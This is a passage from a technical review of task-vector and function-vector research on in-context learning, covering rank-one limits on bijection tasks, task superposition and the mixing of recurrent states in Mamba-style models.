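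They also looked for heads that represent a concept the same way in every format. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were on every pair of prompts, and how well those similarities matched whether the two prompts shared a concept. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads are almost entirely different from those behind function vectors, with no overlap between the top five of each kind in any of the four models.

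The difference shows up when the vectors compete with a prompt. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B three examples of English antonyms, then two of English-to-French translation, then the query "salty". Without a vector, the model favoured the French translation. They added an antonym vector from each format and recorded which token gained the most probability:

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
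|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | *sweet* (+56 points) | *sweet* (+49) |
| Open-ended French | *su*, as in *sucré* (+31) | *sweet* (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | *sweet* (+35) |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model start a multiple-choice answer, while all three concept vectors made it produce the English antonym. But concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. They can strengthen a task only when the prompt already gives examples of it, so they can't replace function vectors in Todd and colleagues' composition test.

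Format dependence matters for sums because it gives vectors from similar prompts a large common part. If two tasks' vectors have a cosine of 0.90, about 90% of each vector's squared length is common to both and only 10% is specific to its task. A plain sum contains the common part twice, while an average contains it once but halves the part specific to each task. The formula for Last-Capital avoids both problems because it adds two vectors and subtracts a third, which leaves one copy of the common part. Adding a capitals vector to a French vector leaves two copies, and could fail for that reason alone. A simple check would be to subtract the average vector over many tasks from one of the two before adding them.

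## What a single in-context task vector cannot represent

The in-context task vectors of Hendel and colleagues, each copied from the last arrow of a prompt, rest on the idea that in-context learning has two stages. If $S$ is the list of examples, $x$ the query and $T$ the transformer, then

$$T([S,x])\approx f\big(x;\,v(S)\big)$$

The lower layers compress the examples into a vector $v(S)$ that doesn't depend on the query, and the upper layers apply that vector to the query without using the examples again. If this is right, everything the model has learned from the prompt fits in one vector.

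Hendel and colleagues checked both stages. In LLaMA 7B, they made 50 vectors per task from different examples and dummy queries, and vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. They then inserted one task's vector into a prompt with examples of another. When the examples showed past tenses and the vector came from "-ing" forms, the model gave the right "-ing" form 95% of the time. The model also did the vector's task 77% of the time with a vector for capital letters and examples of "next letter", and 78% of the time with a vector for the first item in a list and examples of the last item.

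All of their tasks have one-token answers, and they expect that more complex tasks may need more than a single vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed only if it works about as well as giving the model examples and better than a prompt without any. Changing letters to upper case or to lower case meets that standard, but switching each letter to its opposite case does not.

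### One example made from many

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains this failure with the linear combination conjecture, which holds that an inserted task vector acts like a single example formed as a weighted mix of the original ones. Wang and colleagues later found that a prompt's function vector is close to a weighted sum of single-example vectors, which supports the conjecture's account of how the vector forms. The limit on which tasks the vector can represent comes from the conjecture's other claim, that the vector acts like a single example.

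Dong and colleagues derive the limit in a linear-attention transformer, which weights earlier tokens by plain dot products instead of the usual softmax. Each example is a pair of vectors, an input $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, and some unknown matrix turns inputs into answers. Earlier theory had found that the best single layer of this kind predicts the answer to a query $x$ as $Mx$, where

$$M\propto\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i^\top$$

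Up to scale, $M$ is what one step of gradient descent from zero gives on the squared error over the examples. Each example contributes a matrix that outputs $y_i$ multiplied by the dot product of $x_i$ and the query. With ten examples, $M$ can have rank ten, so its outputs can vary in ten independent directions.

A task vector replaces the ten examples by one mixed example with weights $\beta_i$:

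$$x_v=\sum_i\beta_ix_i,\qquad y_v=\sum_i\beta_iy_i,\qquad M_v\propto y_vx_v^\top,\qquad M_vx\propto(x_v^\top x)\,y_v$$

This matrix has rank one, so the output is a multiple of $y_v$ for every query, and only its size and sign can change. The mixing also loses the information about which answer goes with which input. Multiplying out $y_vx_v^\top$ gives terms that pair Cairo with Poland as well as terms that pair Cairo with Egypt.

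Such a matrix can almost never swap two vectors. Suppose that $M_v=ab^\top$ sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, and neither is zero. Every output of $M_v$ is a multiple of $a$, so $x$ and $y$ lie on the same line and $y=cx$ for some number $c$. Then

$$x=M_vy=c\,M_vx=cy=c^2x$$

so $c^2=1$, and either $y=x$ or $y=-x$. Both cases are possible, with $M_v=\pm xx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$.

### Tasks that run in both directions

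Dong and colleagues turned this into a test with what they call bijection tasks. They combined a task with its inverse, so that a prompt might read "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". Every input has a single right answer, but the input determines which way to go. The table gives accuracy in Llama-7B with ten examples in the prompt, followed by accuracy with a task vector instead:

| Task | Forwards | Backwards | Both ways | If the vector only went one way |
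|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 0.48 |
| English to French | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.39 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 | 0.38 |
| English to Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Present to "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Present to past | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.33 | 0.47 |
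| Present to past participle | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Copy a letter | – | – | 1.00 / 0.98 | – |
| Antonym | – | – | 0.83 / 0.73 | – |

The last column is half the average of the vector's two one-way scores. A vector that always applied the same direction would score about this much if half of the queries needed each direction. The actual two-way scores are all within 0.14 of this value. For letters, Dong and colleagues report that the vector produces the right letter but doesn't determine which case it should be in.

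Some rows are weaker evidence because the model also does poorly there when given the examples themselves. Accuracy with ten examples falls from 0.98 to 0.52 when the past-tense task covers both directions, so the model barely learns that task from the prompt. The best evidence comes from the tasks on letters, "-ing" forms and plurals, where accuracy is still at least 0.76 with the examples and 25 to 45 points lower with the vector.

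Dong and colleagues expected the two exceptions, copying and antonyms. Copying corresponds to $y=x$, and they treat antonyms as $y=-x$.

### How far the proof reaches

Taken literally, the rank-one argument rules out much more than two-way tasks. If the output is always a multiple of $y_v$, its size doesn't affect which word scores highest, so the model could give only two answers, one for positive multiples and one for negative, and couldn't produce 26 capital letters. Yet with the real vector for upper case, the model answers correctly 91% of the time, so the layers above the vector must do more than apply a rank-one map.

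The exceptions, copying and antonyms, have the same problem. A rank-one matrix can copy one vector, but copying 26 letters represented by independent vectors takes a matrix of rank 26. Reversing the sign of independent vectors takes the same rank as copying them. The proof therefore doesn't explain why real task vectors succeed at these two tasks. A simpler reason may be that each task applies one rule to every input, so the model never has to choose the direction of the mapping.

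Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified model leaves out the effects of normalisation and cross-layer interactions, and may not capture the complexity of real models. They reproduced task vectors in small linear-attention models, where an inserted vector worked about as well as one real example. But they tested only rank-one tasks, so the experiment couldn't have shown a failure on higher-rank tasks.

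In real language models, the conjecture fits how the vector forms better than how it acts. Just below the best layer for inserting the vector, the final arrow gathers information from all the answers, which is consistent with the conjecture. However, an inserted vector can be much more useful than one ordinary example. In Llama-13B, accuracy on grammatical tasks was 85.2% with the inserted vector and 56.2% with a single example in the prompt.

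Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, propose a different account, in which the model adds the task vector to the query's own representation. Their theory covers a transformer with softmax attention, normalisation and a residual stream. A country consists mainly of a part $b$ that identifies it, plus a small amount of the "capital" direction $a$, and its capital city is $a+b$:

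$$\underbrace{(0.1a+b)}_{\text{China}}+a=1.1a+b\approx\underbrace{a+b}_{\text{Beijing}}$$

Each country keeps its own $b$, so different countries get different capitals, which a rank-one map can't produce. As with word-vector offsets, adding $a$ a second time doesn't lead back from Beijing to China, so this account also predicts failure on two-way tasks. The bijection results therefore can't distinguish the two theories. Bu and colleagues limit their claim to factual recall with one-token answers.

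The failure might also depend on where the vector is extracted. In a two-way prompt, the model can choose a direction only after it has read the query, and it may store that choice at the arrow. A vector taken from a prompt that ends in "d →" would then encode "upper case", and inserting it after "D" would overwrite the correct choice. If so, accuracy should be high when the new query has the same case as the one used for extraction and low otherwise. Scoring these two groups of queries separately would test this.

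A single vector can hold a lot of information. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) compressed instructions like "Given a country, return its capital", rather than examples, into one vector. A small trained network assigns a weight to each token of the instruction, and the vector is the weighted sum of the tokens' activations at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. They insert it at layer 2, which leaves most of the model to process it. On eight kinds of task, accuracy was 85.4% with the vector, 86.9% with the full instruction and 34.0% with neither. On three kinds that the network hadn't trained on, accuracy was 63.0% with the vector and 95.0% with the full instruction.

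In a preliminary experiment, Ardoin and colleagues also found that one vector could encode nine families of tasks in a one-billion-parameter model without a clear drop in accuracy. The bijection results may therefore reflect the limits of vectors copied from the arrow token more than the limits of vectors in general. Training a vector directly on a bijection task would show whether any single vector can represent one.

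### Several vectors at once

Dong and colleagues tried to get around the limit by inserting more vectors. They put a few real examples in the prompt and overwrote every arrow, each with a vector from a different ten-example prompt for the same task. These are the average accuracies (%) on the two-way tasks in Llama-13B:

| Real examples in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at all arrows |
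|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 50.7 | – |
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

The extra vectors add only 1.3 to 2.1 points, except in Pythia-12B, where they add less than one. Scores varied by one or two points between repeated trials, but the extra vectors raise the score in every row. Adding four real examples raises the single-vector score much more, by about 20 points.

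Dong and colleagues attribute the small gain to causal attention, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones. The last arrow is the only one that can pool information from the whole prompt, so the model relies on it most. Hendel and colleagues' experiment with conflicting tasks supports this, because overwriting that one arrow was usually enough to override all the examples.

### Vectors that depend on the query

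Another approach is to compute a new vector for each query. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* does this with a matrix. Let $h(x)$ be the model's final-layer state for a query without examples, and $h_S(x)$ the state with them. The method uses 256 unlabelled queries to find the matrix $A$ that best predicts the difference, with a penalty on large entries, and then adds the prediction:

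$$A\,h(x)\approx h_S(x)-h(x),\qquad h_{\text{new}}(x)=h(x)+A\,h(x)$$

On eight text-classification tasks, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy from 63.5% to 75.5%. The best fixed vector reached 70.8%, and 30 examples in the prompt reached 82.7%. Despite its name, Linear Task Vector stores a matrix with about 17 million entries, compared with 4,096 for an ordinary vector in the same model. With 256 queries, $A$ can have a rank of up to 256, so the rank-one argument doesn't apply. However, the published comparisons cover classification and regression but not two-way tasks.

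Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact identity. For one attention head, let $w$ be the share of attention that goes to tokens outside the examples, $u'$ the output that the head would give if it could attend only to those tokens, and $b$ the contribution of the examples. The head's actual output is then

$$u=w\,u'+b$$

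For any one prompt, $w$ and $b$ depend on the query. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues average them over 32 queries and apply the averages to new queries that come without examples. The correction still varies with the input, because $w$ multiplies an output that the head computes from the new query.

They tested this on tasks such as reversing a sequence and removing duplicates from it. The table gives accuracy (%), with eight examples used for every method:

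| Model | Task | Examples in prompt | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Upper case | 100.0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reverse | 67.2 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Deduplicate | 76.6 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Upper case | 100.0 | 88.3 | 50.8 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reverse | 48.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Deduplicate | 37.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 28.1 |

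Fixed vectors fail at most, but not all, of the harder tasks. On Deduplicate in Qwen3-8B, the function vector recovers about three quarters of the accuracy that the model gets from in-context examples. Over ten random choices of examples, it averaged 55.8%, compared with 63.9% for the operator.

The operator may do better because it depends on the query, because it acts in many more places, or both. It acts at every layer, on the tokens of the query and on each token of the answer as the model writes it. In Qwen3-4B, limiting the operator to the fixed words of the prompt template reduced its accuracy on Reverse from 39.1% to 7.8%, so much of the gain on that task comes from acting in more places. Removing either $w$ or $b$ from the template-only version reduced accuracy to zero on every lexical and algorithmic task, which shows that the method needs both parts. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues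 conclude more broadly that an additive change alone is insufficient, but an ordinary task vector scored 43.8% on translation in the same model, so fixed vectors can still work in other ways.

Methods that train a network to produce a vector for each input can also do well, but they need more data. One of them, Adaptive Task Vectors, beat the operator on Deduplicate in Qwen3-4B (26.6% to 17.2%), but only with 128 training examples instead of eight.

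Xiong, Sinha and colleagues also pool operators by averaging them across separate batches of examples, which worked better than extracting one operator from a long prompt. Adding query-dependent corrections for two different tasks, however, would risk the same interference as adding weight changes, since each correction would also act on the other task's queries.

### Two answers at once

A prompt can also contain examples of several tasks that give different answers to the same query. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts in which sums had answers in digits, English, French or Spanish, with 20 examples of each in random order. For "91 + 83 →", Llama-3 70B assigned one form of the right answer a probability of 0.52 and the other three 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11. The researchers call this task superposition. It also appeared in a small model they trained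 on prompts with only one task each, so it doesn't require training on mixed prompts.

Averaging task vectors has a similar effect. In Llama-3 8B, Xiong, Cai and colleagues formed

$$v=\lambda v_1+(1-\lambda)v_2$$

for pairs of tasks such as writing a number in German and in Italian. With the mixed vector in place, both answers received some probability, and for that pair they were usually the two most likely outputs. But irrelevant outputs took a larger share than with a mixed prompt, and the split followed $\lambda$ less closely. Vectors extracted from mixed prompts also lay between the single-task vectors, roughly in proportion to the mix. That finding comes from a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the tasks, which can hide other differences.

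Splitting probability between two answers is not task composition. If $p_t$ is the weight that the model gives to task $t$, and $P_t(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under that task alone, superposition is roughly

$$P(y\mid x)\approx\sum_tp_t\,P_t(y\mid x)\le\max_tP_t(y\mid x)$$

A weighted mixture of tasks can't make an answer more likely than the best single task does, so mixing capitals and translation leaves *Le Caire* improbable. Xiong, Cai and colleagues describe the sums in other languages as a composition of addition and translation, but their prompts included worked examples of sums with French answers. The model had therefore seen the combined task and didn't have to build it from its parts.

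Superposition isn't multi-task addition either, in which the input must determine which task the model does. It is also short-lived, because once the model has written the first token of one answer, it tends to continue with that task alone. Xiong, Cai and colleagues call this "generation collapse".

Superposition suggests another explanation for the bijection results. A vector from a prompt that changes letters both ways may be a blend of "upper case" and "lower case", which would make both forms of the right letter likely for every query. If the vector instead encodes only one case, fixed by the extraction prompt, nearly all the probability should go to one form. Both explanations predict an accuracy of about one half, but the model's output probabilities would distinguish them.

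## Mixing task states in recurrent networks

A recurrent network that has learned a task from examples in its prompt must hold that task in its state, so the state is an obvious place to try task arithmetic. But so far, the best evidence that recurrent networks can combine tasks by addition comes from adding their inputs.

### Adding instructions in small networks

In 2019, neuroscientists trained a network of 256 recurrent units on 20 tasks, most of them common in experiments with monkeys. In Go, a stimulus appears at some angle on a circle and the network must respond in the same direction. In Anti, it must respond in the opposite direction. In the delayed versions, the stimulus disappears before the response, so the network has to remember the angle. Each task has its own rule input, which is 1 throughout trials of that task and 0 in all others.

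After training, the group switched on several rule inputs at once, setting some of them to −1. In the choice tasks below, the network receives two stimuli through two senses and must pick the stronger one using only one sense.

| Task to perform | Rule inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed Anti | Anti + Delayed Go − Go | Worked well |
| Delayed choice by sense 1 | Delayed choice by sense 2 + choice by sense 1 − choice by sense 2 | Worked better than the other combinations |
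| Respond if two stimuli match | Respond if categories match + respond if stimuli differ − respond if categories differ | Failed |

The group also tested incomplete sums. Anti plus Delayed Go, without the subtraction, did not produce Delayed Anti, so the full expression matters.

The result is less surprising once the network's equation is written out. With $r_t$ as the activity of the units, $s_t$ as the stimulus and $c_i$ as the value of rule input $i$, and leaving out noise,

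$$r_t=(1-\alpha)\,r_{t-1}+\alpha f\Big(W r_{t-1}+U s_t+\sum_i c_i w_i+b\Big)$$

The vector $w_i$ holds the learned connections from rule input $i$ to the units. Rule inputs affect the network only through the sum $\sum_i c_iw_i$. If training happens to produce $w_{\text{Delayed Anti}}\approx w_{\text{Anti}}+w_{\text{Delayed Go}}-w_{\text{Go}}$, the combined instruction is nearly the same vector as the real Delayed Anti instruction, and the network will behave in nearly the same way. The learned connections did have this kind of structure. The 20 training tasks included Delayed Anti with its own rule input, so the sum reproduced an instruction the network already had rather than creating a new task.

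In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied what rule inputs do inside similar networks, trained on up to 15 tasks. They looked for fixed points, states the network stays in while its input is constant. A ring of fixed points can store an angle because each angle has its own point on the ring. Different memory tasks shared the same ring, and two tasks that required remembering a category shared a pair of separate fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues call these reusable structures dynamical motifs.

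Driscoll and colleagues then blended the rule inputs of Delayed Go and Delayed Anti in small steps, and the ring persisted at every step. The two tasks differed mainly while the stimulus was present, when the rules sent the network's state towards different fixed points. If "remember the angle" and "reverse the angle" are separate motifs, it makes sense that Delayed Go minus Go leaves something like "remember", which can be added to Anti. But they leave open why linear combinations of rule inputs should work.

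In their own test of composition, they trained networks on every task except delayed Anti, froze them, and then trained only the vector $w_i$ for a new rule input. The networks learned the missing task. They learned it about as fast when the earlier training covered only two tasks, one with the reversal and one with the memory. When the earlier training left out the reversal, learning was much slower or failed. Two of the matching tasks had motifs that no other task shared, and the networks learned them less well this way. That fits the failed sum in the table, although the two studies used different sets of tasks.

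Networks trained on several tasks may not form separate motifs for them. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analyses 20 networks, each trained on five choice tasks. While the rule cue was on, activity for four of the tasks fell in largely the same subspace, and the cue became mostly redundant. Only the task that presented its options one after another had a subspace nearly orthogonal to the others. For the four overlapping tasks, subtracting one rule input from another would probably have little effect.

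All the performance tests above changed the inputs. The 2019 group also measured hidden states and found that the step from Go to Delayed Go was similar to the step from Anti to Delayed Anti in a two-dimensional projection of the activity. The four states form the same parallelogram as in word-vector analogies, but the group did not test this by writing a summed state into the network.

Adding inputs and adding states are different operations because the function $f$ is nonlinear. Suppose $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and two instructions give a unit inputs of 2 and −3. Each instruction alone produces an activity of 2 or 0, respectively, so adding the states gives 2. Adding the inputs gives −1, which $f$ turns into an activity of 0. A rule input also stays on for the whole trial, whereas a state that an experimenter sets once can fade or be overwritten.

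### A library of task states

*State Soup*, by Pióro and colleagues, tests arithmetic on states directly in a language model that learned its tasks from prompts. They gave Mamba-2.8b prompts for the six word tasks that Todd and colleagues had used most, and saved a library of ten states per task, each from a different set of 32 examples.

They first tested whether they could use the library to identify the task in a short prompt. They ran the model on a few new examples, took the state at layer 32 of 64, and looked for the library state with the highest cosine similarity. With two examples, the closest state reliably came from the right task, and for some tasks one example was enough.

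This shows that a state can identify the prompt it came from, but the prompt's rule may not be what identifies it. Prompts for capitals are full of country names, and prompts for past tenses are full of verbs, so a state that recorded only the kind of vocabulary could pass the test. Pióro and colleagues also projected states from more tasks into two dimensions, including versions of tasks with shuffled answers, which keep the words but remove the rule. States for tasks that Mamba can't learn also formed clusters. They take this as a sign that the essence of a task is easy to decode from the state, but it also suggests that states can cluster without a rule that the model can apply. The clusters were much clearer with t-SNE, a projection method that emphasises local groupings, than with principal components. A harder retrieval test would use a library in which every task has the same input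 words.

Next, they averaged states from the same task, keeping the total at 32 examples. Averaging worked poorly when each state came from very few examples. With four examples per state, the average of eight states did as well as one sequence of all 32 examples, or slightly better. The model apparently needs to read a few examples together for averaging to work well, perhaps because a single pair like "let → let" can be ambiguous.

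Finally, they combined retrieval with averaging. After the model read a few examples, they averaged its state with the most similar state in the library, and the model answered a new question from the averaged state. This improved accuracy, especially when the prompt had very few examples. To keep the test fair, they built the library from one half of each dataset and took the test questions from the other half. The retrieved state probably accounts for most of the improvement, since it summarises 32 examples and the prompt may contain only one or two. Retrieval is still useful, because loading a saved state takes the same amount of compute however many examples it summarises.

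### The exact rule for joining two sequences

Pióro and colleagues also derived a way to combine states that respects the order of the text. In one layer of a state-space model,

$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, $A_t$ controls how much of the old state remains and $B_t$ controls what the new token adds. Suppose that the layer has read tokens 1 to $k$ and then reads tokens $k+1$ to $t$. Each new token multiplies the old state by another $A$ and adds a term that doesn't depend on the old state. Those added terms build up exactly the state that the layer would have reached by starting from zero at token $k+1$. So

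$$h_{1:t}=\big(A_t\cdots A_{k+2}A_{k+1}\big)\,h_{1:k}+h_{k+1:t}$$

where $h_{i:j}$ is the state after reading only tokens $i$ to $j$. Two computers could read the two halves separately and then combine their states without any error, as long as the second one also kept the product of its $A$ matrices. Efficient training methods for these models compute that product anyway. Pióro and colleagues call the rule A-decay mixing.

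A layer with a single number as its state makes this concrete. Let $h_t=0.5\,h_{t-1}+x_t$, starting from zero. The inputs (2, 4) give $0.5\cdot2+4=5$, and the inputs (6, 8) give $0.5\cdot6+8=11$. Reading all four in order gives 2, 5, 8.5 and finally 12.25. The rule gives the same answer, because the second pair halves the old state twice:

$$0.5^2\cdot5+11=0.25\cdot5+11=12.25$$

The plain mean of the two states is 8. With the pairs in the opposite order, the rule gives $0.25\cdot11+5=7.75$, while the mean is still 8.

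The mean is therefore wrong as a substitute for reading the text in order, but it may suit examples of a task, because their order is arbitrary. The first pair's state counts for a quarter as much as the second pair's in the joined sequence, but equally in the mean. This could be one reason why an average of several states sometimes did slightly better than one long prompt, where early examples have had more time to fade.

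The rule requires the layer to be linear in its previous state, but not in its input. In Mamba, $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the current input, and the rule still holds within a layer because both computations use the same $A_t$ and $B_t$. But adding two input streams would not add their states, even in a single Mamba layer.

### Why stacking layers breaks the rule

A real model has many layers, and each layer after the first takes its input from the layer below. The lower layer's output depends on all the text processed so far. When the second half of a text is processed alone, that output lacks the influence of the first half, so the upper layer receives different inputs than it would if the whole text were processed in order.

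Extending the example to two layers shows the size of the error. Let the second layer have state $g_t=0.5\,g_{t-1}+h_t$, so that its input is the first layer's state:

| Inputs | First layer's states | Second layer's states |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 2, 5 | 2, 6 |
| 6, 8 | 6, 11 | 6, 14 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 5, 8.5, 12.25 | 2, 6, 11.5, 18 |

Applying the rule to the second layer gives $0.25\cdot6+14=15.5$, but the true state is 18. The missing 2.5 comes from the first pair, which still affects the first layer while it processes the second pair. In this fully linear example, treating both layers as one larger system would recover it. Mamba has nonlinear steps between the layers, and the inputs also determine $A_t$ and $B_t$, so no such simple correction exists. Each Mamba layer also contains a short convolution that combines each token with the few just before it. If the text is split, the first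 tokens after the split lose that context.

Pióro and colleagues measured how much this matters on 10,000 passages of news text. They cut each passage into three chunks of 100 tokens and compared how well the model predicted the third chunk from four starting states. The state from reading the first two chunks in order worked best, followed by A-decay mixing, which beat both the plain mean and the state from the second chunk alone. A-decay mixing therefore preserves some, but not all, of the useful information from the first chunk.

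Even a perfect joining rule wouldn't compose tasks. Joining a state from capitals with a state from English-to-French translation would give the state of a model that had read both sets of examples in one prompt, and nothing in that prompt indicates that the capital should be named in French. Xiong, Cai and colleagues found that in transformers, mixed examples can divide the probability between the separate tasks' answers. The linear recurrence is a good reason to expect pooling to work, but it gives little reason to expect a composed answer, such as *Le Caire* for Egypt.

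### Fifteen in French

*State Soup* describes one result that looks like task composition. Pióro and colleagues mixed the state after a counting prompt, "one → two → ... → fourteen →", with a state from English-to-French examples. The model's next word was *quinze*, French for "fifteen".

Neither task should produce this answer alone. Continuing the count gives *fifteen*, and translating the last number gives *quatorze*. But they had to use a weighted mean to get the result:

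$$h=w\,h_{\text{count}}+(1-w)\,h_{\text{French}}$$

They acknowledge that they did not study such mixtures quantitatively. Their introduction mentions "a few successful instances" of task arithmetic, but they describe only this one. Judging how unusual the result is would require a success rate over many pairs of tasks, with the weight chosen on separate examples.

The weighting makes a lucky success more likely. As $w$ falls from 1 to 0, the model's prediction has to change from the counting state's answer to the French state's answer. *Quinze* is a plausible intermediate answer because it is both the next number and a French word. The earlier log-probability example showed that an answer that is fairly probable under both specialists can overtake the top answer of each. If something similar happens here, composition would work when the combined answer is fairly probable under both states,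 and fail when one task has to be applied to the other's result.

The French state may also have contributed only a preference for French, not the task of translation. Mixing the counting state with a state from ordinary French prose would test this. The other missing comparison is a single prompt that contains the translation examples followed by the count. If that prompt also produces *quinze*, the mixture is reproducing what the model does when both sets of examples are in its context.

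The counting state also differs from the task vectors in earlier sections because it already contains the input, which is the current position in the count. The model only has to write the next word. A stronger demonstration would mix two task states and then give the model many new inputs.

### Later work on states and recurrent models

As of early December 2026, no research preprint appears to measure what happens when states from different tasks are added, subtracted or combined into analogies. Follow-up work has gone in other directions. *Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models* (2025) and *Weighted State Souping for Efficient Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) mix states for the text they hold. *S0 Tuning* (2026) finds a good initial state for a task by gradient descent instead of taking it from a prompt. Adding these trained states, like adding trained activation vectors,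 wouldn't show whether states taken from prompts can be added.

Quantitative tests across tasks do exist for the weights of recurrent models. *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026) merged Mamba2 specialists for four text-classification tasks, covering news topics, encyclopaedia entries, question types and film reviews. After four passes through the data, the specialists averaged 89–91% on their own tasks and showed little transfer to the others. Task arithmetic and TIES both beat plain weight averaging at the best settings tried for each. The weight changes are the same for every input, so these results are not evidence about whether states can be added.

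The closest quantitative work on states concerns behaviours. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) computed steering vectors for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, in Mamba-2.8b and RWKV-v5, a recurrent model with 7 billion weights. They used the same averaging method as the earlier work on Llama 2, but averaged differences between the models' states for contrasting answers. Adding a multiple of this average to the state changed the models' answers.

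Paulo and colleagues also steered the state and the residual stream together, using a vector for the same behaviour in each. This had slightly more effect than steering either one alone, but for every behaviour the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. They suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state, so steering the state as well partly repeats that change.

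One of their examples has the form of an analogy. They took the state for the request "Tell me a story about dogs" in the RWKV model and changed it to

$$h_{\text{story}}+0.5\,\big(h_{\text{“Use French.”}}-h_{\text{“Write in English.”}}\big)$$

The model then wrote a story in French about a dog called Harry. They added the vector once, just before the reply, because the state carries it forward. Like *quinze*, this is a single illustration, and it combines a request with an output language. The result makes the simpler explanation of *quinze* more plausible, since a difference between states can switch the language without any translation examples.

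### Function vectors without much attention

Function vectors are another way to look for tasks in recurrent models. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, applied Todd and colleagues' patching method to models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, including Mamba, its successor Mamba2, and two hybrids, Hymba and Zamba2, which combine state-space layers with attention. They treated the parts of each state-space layer as attention heads, counting one head per Mamba layer and many per Mamba2 layer. They then added the average outputs of the top 2–20% of heads for a task to prompts without examples.

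On 17 tasks that draw on stored knowledge, such as capitals and antonyms, this clearly improved Mamba's accuracy but hardly changed Mamba2's. Removing the same heads' task-specific output hurt Mamba2 about as much as it hurt the other models, so those heads do contribute. The researchers suggest that each of Mamba2's many heads is too small to capture a task on its own. Mamba2 may also need the task in its state, and an output added at the last token reaches the state too late.

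In both hybrids, most of the benefit came from the attention heads. Adding the vectors only to the state-space part helped slightly on the knowledge tasks but reduced accuracy on 16 tasks that require understanding a passage. If attention carries most of the task information, repeating *State Soup* in a hybrid model by mixing only the recurrent states would leave much of that information out.

Wang and colleagues added head outputs, not recurrent states, and only for one task at a time. A head's output is what the layer reads from its state for the current token, so adding to it immediately affects the layers above but leaves that layer's own state unchanged. Todd and colleagues tested sums of function vectors from different tasks in transformers. Testing such sums in Mamba, where single vectors already work, would be an easy next experiment.

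### What can be read from a recurrent state

Adding states makes more sense if they contain information in a form that the rest of the model can use. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, looked for such information in three generations of Mamba. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes to a layer's state would affect the model's final residual stream, averaged over 1,000 passages. This produces a matrix that turns a state into a ranking of words.

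They tested it on prompts that require an unstated intermediate idea. For each prompt, they checked how highly the lens ranked that idea and converted the ranks into a score from 0 to 1. The scores for Mamba-2, with 2.7 billion weights, were:

| Kind of prompt | Residual stream | State | Both | Both, with the state scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Several languages | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
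| Order of arithmetic | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Poetry | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Association | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correcting typos | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The state was more informative than the residual stream in every row, and combining the two usually helped further. Shuffling the numbers in the state removed most of the advantage, except in poetry, where all the scores were low.

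The state also retains concepts that disappear from the residual stream. When a question mentioned the Space Needle without naming its city, the lens ranked *Seattle* first in one layer's state from the word "Needle" to the end of the question. In the residual stream, *Seattle* dropped out of the top 100 partway through and returned only at the end. After lists of 80 words, about six to eight of the earlier words still appeared among the lens's top five predictions in at least one layer, depending on the model. The state may hold more, because the count includes only what the lens can detect.

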